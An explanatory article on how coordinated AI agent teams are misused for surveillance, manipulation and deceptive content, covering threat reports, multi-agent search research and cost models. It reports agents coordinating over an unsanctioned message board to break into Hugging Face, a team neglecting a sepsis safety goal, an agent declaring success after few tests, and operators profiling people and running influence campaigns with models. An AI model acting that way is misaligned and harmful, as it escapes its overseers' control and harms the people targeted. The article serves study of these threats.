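# Misuse of coordinated AI agent teams for surveillance, manipulation and deceptive content

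## What an agent team is and what counts as misusing one

Misusing AI agent teams means using several cooperating AI programs to watch people, manipulate them or feed them misleading material. Governments, companies and political groups did this long before AI, with analysts, writers and paid commenters. The worry about agent teams is mostly about cost, because work that once took a staffed office may now take one person and a subscription. How far that is true depends on the part of the work.

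The basic component of an agent team is a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Anthropic's Claude is one, and OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on others. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as web search or code. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent receives a task in plain words, breaks it into subtasks, makes a plan and carries it out with its tools. An agent asked to find a company's owner might search a business register, find that the owner is a holding company, search for that company's owner, and continue until it finds a person's name.

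An agent team is a group of agents that work on one goal and exchange findings or divide the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a typical team for writing software. A project manager agent splits the task into eight parts and gives each to a coding agent. Every agent has its own role, tools and conversation. No agent can see another's reasoning, so they share information only through messages or files in a shared folder. Researchers usually call such a group a multi-agent system, though that term can also cover agents that compete. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it in the narrower sense, for agents "coordinating toward a shared goal".

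The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agents' goal and uses the result. Many operators rent a model that runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can examine their requests and close their accounts. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run it unsupervised.

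Operators can keep a team in the background or put it in front of the public. A background team searches, sorts, writes up what it finds and reports to its operator, and the people in its files never encounter it. A persona network is a set of fake accounts or identities that one operator runs and presents as separate people. It need not involve agents, since human staff at "troll farms" ran such accounts by hand for years. An operator can also combine the two forms. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated campaigns in which a manager component never posts. It reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends instructions to the accounts that do post. A social media company may notice those accounts, but it is much less likely to notice a team that only reads.

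A network of personas is an AI swarm if the agents behind them keep their identities and memory, coordinate, and adapt with little human direction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first.

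### Misuse, malfunction and attack

Misuse means that the operator has set a harmful goal, though agents can also do harm when nobody has set one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious use, which is intentional, from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended.

Teams seem prone to failures of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues asked single agents and teams to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With two other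 models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job, without any of them taking responsibility for overall safety. The operator in this test had no harmful intent. Similarly, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, although OpenAI had not given them that goal, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

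Outsiders who attack somebody else's team pose a different problem, because the harmful goal is the intruder's and the remedy is mostly computer security. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the material that another person's agents read, among the techniques of opportunistic criminals. A thief who uses a stolen access key to set up his own agents, however, is an operator. Anthropic describes one attacker who did this for about three weeks.

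Three kinds of harmful goal matter most for agent teams. Surveillance is collecting and combining information about people without their agreement, in order to identify, profile or track them. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Deceptive content is material that misleads its audience about the facts or about who made it.

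An invented example shows how surveillance, manipulation and deceptive content connect. A firm wants a town council to approve a quarry. Its agents conduct surveillance by reading five years of council minutes and the public posts of all eleven councillors. They report that one councillor is undecided, has a brother with a failing haulage business, and trusts a particular retired engineer. To manipulate this councillor, the firm has an agent write as a former colleague of the engineer and mention sympathetically how many hauliers the quarry would save. The agents also noticed that residents worry about their wells, so a newly created local news site runs a deceptive article about a water study that never took place. Without the information the agents gathered, the letter and the article would both be generic and probably useless.

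### Hard cases

Defining misuse by the operator's goal is difficult because legitimate work uses the same steps. A journalist who has agents trace the owner of a shell company through registers, photographs and old posts is doing much of what a secret police office does. All Eyes On Wagner, a research project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, confirmed the identities of people behind a pro-Russian media operation in the Central African Republic and gave Anthropic the tip that led to the operation. The project deliberately named people who wished to stay hidden, but this was not misuse, because the aim was to expose a covert operation and the investigators answered publicly for what they found. That defence would not have covered compiling the home addresses of the men's children.

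Anyone can claim such an aim, however. A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul, was presented as a tool for fighting disinformation. An operator's stated aim therefore proves little, and how it uses the results is better evidence.

Market research is hard to separate from surveillance because the techniques can be nearly identical. A shoe company may have agents sort thousands of posts by age group and mood. An operator that Anthropic linked to the surveillance vendor S2T gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning. Consent doesn't fully distinguish the two, since few of the people whose posts a market researcher reads have agreed to it either. A better test is whether the output describes groups or singles out individuals, and what the client can do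 to them. A commercial purpose does not excuse deception, though. Fake grassroots political posts and retail advertisements posing as spontaneous tweets are both deceptive content, and one Kenyan operator used the same workflow to produce them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the actors' true identity or intentions. A political party that campaigns openly under its own name falls outside that definition, even if agents wrote every line. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes judging acceptability by transparency of origin, quality of content, and what the audience is called on to do. Campaigning openly satisfies only the first criterion, since the party can still invent a quotation or urge supporters to violence.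 The borderline case is a party whose agents profile each voter and write to that voter's particular fear, because the voter knows who is writing but not why they received this message. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and no definition is likely to settle the disagreement.

### Where the evidence comes from

What anyone knows about such misuse comes from experiments, simulations, the threat reports of AI companies, and news investigations. They miss different things.

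Persuasion experiments typically measure how much people agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk to a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues summarise, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. This is good evidence of how persuasive the text is, but the participants were given the text, while a real campaign must first find readers, who will also meet opposing views. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined eighty-six papers on generative AI. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics.

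Simulations avoid the ethical problem of manipulating real people. Olejnik and colleagues ran simulations with up to 100,000 actors, comparing each campaign with a matched run that lacked the campaign's accounts. They measured the campaign's effect as the difference in the simulated citizens' attitudes between the two runs. A language model assesses each post, and a rule that the researchers set beforehand then determines how attitudes change. Such a simulation can show that a campaign of a given design runs and how its messages spread under stated assumptions, but the researchers say it does not estimate real-world persuasion.

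AI companies can see actual operators, their instructions and their drafts, which neither method offers, but their view is partial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that such actors combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts, and may use different models at different stages. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but the articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. An operator who uses only open-weight models on private machines would not appear in a provider's records.

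Journalists instead work from leaks, published material and people willing to talk. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Three years later the account that Anthropic banned was being used to build much of what the brochure advertised. A brochure shows what a vendor offers but not what a client ran, and reporters can seldom tell which model did which task. The subjects of their reporting also contest it. The Burke Institute disputed coverage by the newspaper *Le Monde* but, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, did not address UNICEF's denial that it and the institute were partners.

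### What Anthropic's September 2026 report covers

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is the largest collection of recent cases. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, influence operations, fraud and cyberattacks. Nine cases concern influence operations. The operators include governments, state media, private firms, an exiled opposition movement and individuals working alone.

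Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel, and states that they are not typical misuse, so readers can't infer from them how common misuse is or how skilled the average operator is. The cases also come from one provider, which can report only what it detected. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the company's strongest, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models would add.

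Not every case involves an agent team, either. The Kenyan operator was one person using Claude as a fast writing tool, having it write tweets in batches of 50. A network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, comes much closer to a team because its members worked through a shared agent platform whose memory files carried instructions from one session to the next.

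Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and depends on public sources, data from other companies and press reports. Sometimes it has only the operator's claims, as with the Malaysian platform, whose dashboards showed view counts in the millions that Anthropic could not verify. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. In several cases, however, Anthropic closed the accounts before the operation could build an audience, so low engagement alone does not show that the methods are weak.

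### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories based on how far an operation has spread across platforms and communities and who has picked it up.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | A case that Anthropic or OpenAI placed there |
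| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan political tweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute campaign, at the lower end |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Pro-Russian scripts on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
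| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The scale uses only observable data, so an analyst can apply it while an operation is running. Ratings are less uniform than they appear in the table. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. The operation looks closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definition.

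The scale also does not measure effect. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of those targeted. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues the opposite, that only a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, counts as influence, and that reach is at best an intermediate variable. SKEMA Publika's standard is right in principle, but almost no documented operation comes with the data to meet it.

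*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a narrower objection that may matter more for agent teams. It argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but is a poor fit for those that don't need wide exposure. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin cloned a real activist's Telegram account and held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realise that AI was involved. The operation rates only a Two, even though it reached everyone it needed to if those few contacts were its whole intended audience. The scale cannot rate surveillance, because surveillance publishes nothing.

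## How agents search in parallel and pool what they find

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and its answers tend to get worse as the window fills. An agent working alone also follows a single line of search, so an early mistake can waste much of its effort. An operator with thousands of documents to search might want a team because it has several context windows and can follow several lines of search. But it is hard for agents to pass on what they find in a form the others can use, and teams that do this badly often score below a single agent.

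### The steps of a shared search

Suppose a museum wants to know who founded a bicycle maker that closed in the 1950s, when it was founded, where its factories were, and why it failed. The evidence is in newspaper archives, patent files, trade registers and court records, and the firm changed its name twice.

The museum can divide the search, giving one agent the newspapers, another the patents and a third the registers. It can also give all three the whole question, and they will probably search in different directions. This wastes more effort than dividing the search, but it is safer when nobody knows where the answer is, and if two agents reach the same date by different routes, each result provides some check on the other.

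The agents write short notes as they work, recording what they found, which document it was in, and what they ruled out. The patent agent notes that a 1911 patent gives an earlier name for the firm. The newspaper agent, which had searched only under the later name, has found nothing from before 1920. It reads the note, searches again under the earlier name, and finds a 1904 report on the opening of the firm's first workshop.

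Someone then has to merge the notes. The register agent gives 1906 as the founding year, but an agent rechecks both documents and finds that 1906 is when the partners registered a company. This kind of checking is easy to do badly. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent assigned to test software may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.

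### A lead agent or a shared store

Many teams have a lead agent that assigns the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such team from 2025. The lead makes a plan and saves it outside its context window so the plan isn't lost if the window overflows. It creates other agents and gives each a separate assignment. They search, judge their results and report back. The lead combines the reports and decides whether to send out more agents. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the draft to their sources.

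On the company's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work into smaller tasks and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

Everything passes through the lead, which is the weak point of this design. In the museum's search, the firm's earlier name would reach the newspaper agent only if the lead identified it as relevant and passed it on.

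A shared store removes that bottleneck. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat a hard question as requiring a body of knowledge, K, of which each agent's search uncovers only a fragment. If two agents find the fragments K₁ and K₂, the team holds K₁ ∪ K₂, which is everything that at least one of them found. But if the agents can't communicate, each can reason only from its own fragment. The newspaper agent would stay stuck even though another agent had already found the earlier name.

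In AgentFugue, every agent works on the whole question. Once an agent has gathered a set amount of text, a separate language model condenses that stretch of work, which Hu and colleagues call an episode, into a note on what the agent established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the full text in the agent's context window to free space, while the store keeps the original. Teammates see the notes, and an agent that wants more detail asks for particular episodes and states what it is looking for. The note-keeping model then reads those episodes in full and returns only the relevant parts.

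Hu and colleagues give an example similar to the museum one. The question asked when a certain nineteenth-century store in Shanghai was founded. One of three agents consulted the work of a teammate, which had recorded six candidate stores, the problem with each, and that the right store was still unidentified. The agent tried the strongest of the six, which also failed. It then searched for early dealers in foreign cloth, as the teammate had suggested but not done, and found a document that correctly dated a store called Dafeng to 1853. The other two agents answered 1885 and 1848. The agent was helped mostly by the record of dead ends, which a subordinate's final report to a lead agent might well have left out.

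Experiments don't consistently favour teams with a lead or teams of peers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving all of them the same total budget. On financial analysis, teams with a lead raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, slightly more than teams of peers did. On web research, teams of peers improved on the single agent by 9.2% in relative terms, and teams with a lead by 0.2%.

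In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had teams of ten agents work on technical problems for 12 hours, sharing progress on a forum. When they replaced the forum with a lead agent on three of the tasks, the teams did worse even than agents working independently, because the workers waited for the lead and learned of each other's findings only through it.

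The difference probably lies in the tasks. A financial question splits into regulatory news, company filings and operations, so a lead agent can assign the parts at the start. On Wang and colleagues' problems, any agent's discovery could be what every other agent needed next.

### AgentFugue's results

Hu and colleagues tested teams of two on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions require hard-to-find facts that an agent must piece together from many web pages. WideSearch tests how well agents collect many separate facts, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written questions that depend more on reasoning. In the simple team, a lead splits the question between two agents that can't see each other's work, then writes the answer from their reports. In the flexible team, the lead can also create specialised agents as it goes. AgentFugue has no lead and uses the answer of whichever agent reports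 the most confidence.

| Model | System | BrowseComp (%) | WideSearch (%) | Humanity's Last Exam (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | One agent | 56.2 | 69.7 | 42.0 |
| | Simple team | 59.0 | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| | Flexible team | 56.2 | 72.7 | 44.0 |
| | AgentFugue | 71.2 | 74.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One agent | 36.0 | 65.6 | 34.0 |
| | Simple team | 44.5 | 68.9 | 32.2 |
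| | Flexible team | 45.2 | 70.4 | 31.5 |
| | AgentFugue | 50.0 | 72.3 | 41.0 |

With DeepSeek's model, the simple team added less than three points to the single agent's BrowseComp score, and AgentFugue added fifteen. The gains on WideSearch were much smaller. With Qwen's model, both teams with a lead agent did slightly worse than one agent on Humanity's Last Exam.

The comparison between teams holds the model, the tools and each agent's context window equal. It holds the amount of work only roughly equal. In the simple team, each of the two searching agents could take up to 100 rounds and the lead 50, or 250 in all, while AgentFugue's two agents could take 150 each, or 300. AgentFugue also has an extra language model to keep the notes. Hu and colleagues trained it on example notes, and then by trial and error, rewarding it when the team answered correctly by a short route. The simple team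 had no counterpart, so the 12-point gap measures the store and the trained note-keeper together. The comparison with a single agent is looser still, because two agents can search more than one, and the paper gives no token counts. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

The BrowseComp scores come from a random sample of 200 questions and have no error bars. By a rough calculation, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the simple team's small advantage over one agent could easily be luck, though the 12-point gap probably isn't.

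The design also seems sensitive to tuning. In a separate test on BrowseComp, accuracy ranged from 36% to 58% depending on one setting, the amount of text allowed in the shared store. The notes lost useful evidence when the limit was too low, and stale material crowded it out when the limit was too high. An operator who copied the design without tuning it might gain little.

### Sharing or just spending more

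Teams might do better than single agents simply because they use more computation. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts together, and gave each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had trouble using the text in its context window. Large searches are likely to cause this problem because they fill the window.

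Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, come closest to separating the effect of keeping notes from the effect of sharing them. They built a store that resembles a web search engine. Agents publish notes that cite earlier notes, and a search returns a few results, ranking frequently cited notes higher. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a fixed collection of web documents to answer questions. Four agents with no store answered 38.0% of the questions correctly. The figure rose to 46.8% when each agent could search only its own notes, and to 55.1% when agents could read each other's. About half of the 17-point gain therefore came from keeping searchable notes, and the other half from reading teammates' notes.

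The advantage held when token use was equal. With Claude-5-Sonnet and about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents with the shared store scored 79.8%, compared with 72.0% for four agents that didn't communicate. Still, only 9% of correct answers in teams of two, and 24% in teams of eight, relied on a document that a teammate had opened and the answering agent had not.

Wang and colleagues tried giving a single agent more time instead of adding a second agent on one task, and it barely helped. Doubling the agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared findings for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and gained 5.4 points.

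Teams use many more tokens than single agents. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, an agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as an agent. Anthropic's later guide says teams use 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent for equivalent tasks, because each agent in a team needs its own copy of the background and must summarise its work for the others. Kim and colleagues measured 1.6 to 6.2 times as many. Teams often take longer as well, and the guide describes their main benefit as thoroughness, not speed.

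These ratios depend heavily on the design. Eight agents using Qi and colleagues' store took about 5.4 times as many steps as one agent, because each could reuse what the others had found. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, although the total kept rising as agents were added. Whether the cost is high depends on what human researchers would have charged.

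### When teams do worse

Across all their benchmarks and team designs, Kim and colleagues found an average change of -0.3% compared with a single agent, because large gains and large losses cancelled out.

Teams did worst relative to single agents on tasks whose steps depend on one another. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the best kind of team succeeded 34.6% of the time and the worst 17.0%. For example, a single agent made a stone wall in three quick steps. A team with a lead had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting, though only the third agent's work was necessary. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

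Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule is weak, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, and AgentFugue gained 15 points on a single-agent score of 56.2%. The difference may be because Kim and colleagues' teams exchanged messages and had no searchable store. Their AI models also date from 2025 or earlier.

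Teams also lose effort to duplicated work. Kim and colleagues measured an overlap of 41% to 50% in the work of teams. Some overlap helps catch mistakes, but under a fixed budget it leaves less room for new searches.

Communication between agents can add noise instead of useful information. In one design that Qi and colleagues tested, every agent read everything the others had produced. As the team grew from two agents to sixteen, its token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. A searchable store of notes can also become noisy if it has no way to separate good notes from bad ones. When Qi and colleagues stopped ranking notes by citations, the accuracy of eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.0% to 40.8%.

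Sharing also spreads errors. One of Hu and colleagues' agent teams had to identify a historic building from eight clues, one of which was that it was preserved with the help of someone whose father worked at a university. An agent found a Texas prison building that fitted this clue. The agents recorded in their shared notes that the building failed several other clues, including the city's population, but they also repeatedly described it as the only confirmed match for the clue about the father. The team consulted these notes ten times and still chose the prison, with a stated confidence of 65%, because the agents gave more weight to the one clue that fitted than to the evidence against it. The correct answer was Fort Henry.

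Kim and colleagues report that agents amplified errors 17.2-fold when they worked without communicating and 4.4-fold when they worked under a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, but the teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

Agents also copy each other, which is useful in a small team but leads a large one to settle on a single approach too early. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. On all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, scores fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

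Their remedy is to run several small teams separately and keep the best result. If teams score μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of N teams should score roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). A hundred lone agents have a large N but a low μ, while a single team of a hundred has a higher μ but gains nothing from the second term because N is 1. Ten teams of ten benefit from both terms, and they beat the single large team on all four tasks and the hundred lone agents on 10 of 12. This works when a computer can score every attempt. Some questions, such as when a bicycle maker was founded, have no automatic scorer, and Hu and colleagues found that often an agent on the team had the right answer but the team didn't choose it.

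Communication does not always help, even in small teams. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents that shared information with each other and four that worked without communicating. On one problem the communicating agents were 13% ahead for the same spending, and on another they were slightly behind.

### Which searches repay pooling

The museum's question suits a team well. The records are in separate archives, so agents can work for long stretches without waiting for each other. The records also contain far more text than one agent can hold, and a discovery in one archive, such as the earlier name, changes what is worth looking for in another. A date is also easy to check once an agent has found the right page. One agent would probably do better if the firm's surviving papers fitted in one thin folder. One agent would probably also be better for writing up the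 history, because each paragraph depends on the others and Anthropic advises against splitting work whose parts share so much background.

Reconstructing a person's life from scattered information is much like the museum's search. One BrowseComp-Plus question lists a West African pastor's degrees, mentions that she once hosted a six-episode podcast, and asks for her name.

In a short impact statement, Hu and colleagues warn that agent teams like theirs could be used for high-volume surveillance, strategic manipulation and the production of misleading content. They did not test any of these uses. One of their three benchmarks, BrowseComp, fairly closely resembles the investigative part of surveillance, but none measures persuasion. They also acknowledge that they did not test open-ended report writing, which is closer to the writing on a fake news site.

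The statement proposes four safeguards without going into detail: access control, usage monitoring, confidence levels in shared notes, and ways to keep agents from all thinking alike. Only the first two address misuse. The other two would make a team more accurate for any operator, including a malicious one. No provider could have applied access control or monitoring to Hu and colleagues' Qwen teams, because the researchers hosted the open-weight model themselves.

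## Which costs fall and which remain

The fear that agent teams will spread surveillance and manipulation rests on an argument about cost. Both activities needed skilled people, which limited how much surveillance or manipulation anyone could afford. Agents can now do much of that work. When an activity gets cheaper, people do more of it, including to targets who weren't worth the expense before, so harm rises. The argument is plausible, but each step faces a serious objection, and a lot depends on how much human checking the work still needs.

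### Two earlier estimates

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it cost US agents to track a suspect's car secretly for 28 days. Following the car unnoticed took five FBI agents, at about $50 an hour each, in five cars, which came to $275 an hour, or $184,800 in all. Using a GPS device cost $240, most of which paid for the agents who fitted and removed it. One phone company charged the police $30 a month to report a phone's location.

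The radio beeper, an older device, had cut the cost of tracking a suspect by only about 60%, because two agents still had to drive behind the car. The cost fell much further only when nobody had to follow it. Bankston and Soltani proposed that US courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They drew on Justice Samuel Alito, who had written that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

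Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made a similar estimate for propaganda posts. A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. With a language model, the same person reviews drafts instead, α times as fast as writing them. Each draft also costs IC in model use, and only a share p of the drafts is usable. A usable post then costs:

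(w/(αL) + IC) / p

In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so a post written by hand costs about 36 cents. Reviewing a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, so it costs 6 cents a draft, and the model adds about 1 cent. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs about 9 cents, most of which is still labour.

Musser drew 10,000 sets of values from wide ranges and found that, on average, using a model broke even when a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

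Writing has since become cheaper still. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the model cost of a fraudulent email tailored to its recipient at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. A bigger change is that models can now read the material such a message depends on. Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing what a tracker recorded. That cost may be small for a list of car journeys, but it is large for a person's correspondence.

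In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could find blackmail material in a collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the model each employee's mail and asked it to describe the people the employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At one minute per email, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to read it.

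### A formula and an example

A simple formula covers most of these activities:

Total cost = fixed cost + number of targets × (model cost + human review cost)

As an illustration, suppose an operator wants a report on each of 1,000 people. Without agents, investigators need three hours per person at $50 an hour, the rate in Bankston and Soltani's estimate. With agents, model time costs $3 per person, and an investigator spends ten minutes checking each report. The $3 is within the $1 to $4 that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues paid for an agent to identify the owner of each profile (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

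| Item | By hand | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up the system | $0 | $5,000 |
| Model use | $0 | $3,000 |
| Investigators' time | $150,000 (3,000 hours) | $8,333 (167 hours) |
| Total | $150,000 | $16,333 |

The total cost falls by 89%, and review is now the largest item. A free model would save the operator only 18% of the remaining cost, while cutting review from ten minutes to two would save 41%.

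Because of the fixed cost, agents are cheaper than manual research only above about 36 targets in this example. The quarry firm in the earlier example had eleven councillors to study. Researching them by hand would take 33 hours and cost $1,650, while building this system would cost over $5,000. A firm with that much at stake could always have afforded to investigate eleven people, even without agents. Agents matter more to a firm that wants to do the same in every town in the country or can rent a system somebody else has built.

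The formula also assumes that every report is useful. If only a share p of reports are useful, each useful one costs the cost per target divided by p, as in Musser's model. Rare finds can therefore be expensive even when each search is cheap. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million images from the web for sensitive financial information, at about one cent an image. The model flagged 210 images. People checked them and found 187 harmless, and the researchers ended up with 12 that were truly sensitive, at a cost of over $800 each in model use.

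Adding agents reduces the time needed but not the model cost. If an agent needs 20 minutes per person, one agent working continuously would take about two weeks to cover 1,000 people. Twenty agents working on different people would finish in about 17 hours.

If a team assigned to each person uses four times as many tokens as a single agent, model spending rises by $9,000. That is more than the total review bill, so making reports easier to check can't save enough to cover the increase. But the team might succeed where a single agent fails. If investigators handle the failures by hand and the team solves 100 more cases, it saves 300 hours of their time, or $15,000. An operator who drops the failures saves no labour and pays $90 for each extra report.

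### Was skilled labour the obstacle?

Much of this work was already unskilled and cheap. Musser estimates wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, based on reports on Russian propaganda outfits. Agents are not always cheaper than people at those wages. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmful tasks in phone apps, such as posting abusive comments. A person took 78 seconds per task, which would cost 3 to 21 cents at Musser's wages. Agents built on commercial models cost 4 to 22 cents per task and took about three to four times as long.

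Small open-weight models did better. They ran on a single consumer graphics card, and each task took 44 to 89 seconds and cost almost nothing. In tests on a real phone, two of them completed 78% and 96% of the tasks. So even for simple clicking, cheap human labour deters automation only among operators who rely on commercial models.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. They now differ in orchestration, roughly how well they organise the AI's work. This suggests that technical skill was an obstacle, though a new skill has partly replaced it.

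Well-funded states gain least from this. They already employ investigators and hackers, and Carlini and colleagues thought the models of 2025 would add little to what such states could do. The argument applies mainly to people who could not have hired staff. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone, attacked political parties and media organisations in Europe and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine over tens of millions of stolen and leaked records, which let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so someone else paid for the model.

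### How much human work is left

The example above assumes that agents reduce three hours of work to ten minutes. Evidence from legitimate work suggests much smaller savings. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) modelled security centres, where analysts examine alerts about possible attacks. They assumed, from earlier studies, that a language model cuts the time an analyst spends on a task by about 25%. When the language model is wrong, the analyst has to redo the task. Most of the arrangements they simulated lost money.

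If agents saved the investigators in the example only 25% of their time, each report would still take two and a quarter hours. The total cost would be $120,500, a saving of about 20%, which is hardly enough to support the cost argument.

In Casoria and colleagues' simulations, the amount of human time still needed mattered most, and the price of the model had little effect. With the most accurate models, a centre could spend only about 10% of its normal operating costs up front and still be confident of a profit. Letting the model work without analysts raised that limit to 80–90%. Making wrong answers easy to spot, so that they wasted less time, raised it only to 20%.

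But many malicious operators can tolerate errors that a security centre can't. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of an attacker's attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets scarcer, there is pressure to use the output unchecked. An operator who skips the review in the example saves $8,333, and if the agents then name the wrong person as a dissident, that person suffers most of the harm.

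Some operators still need to check their agents' work carefully. A letter meant to win over one councillor may make him suspicious if it is wrong about his brother's business. Anthropic found that even in highly automated cyber operations, people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results, and reviewed what the agents brought back.

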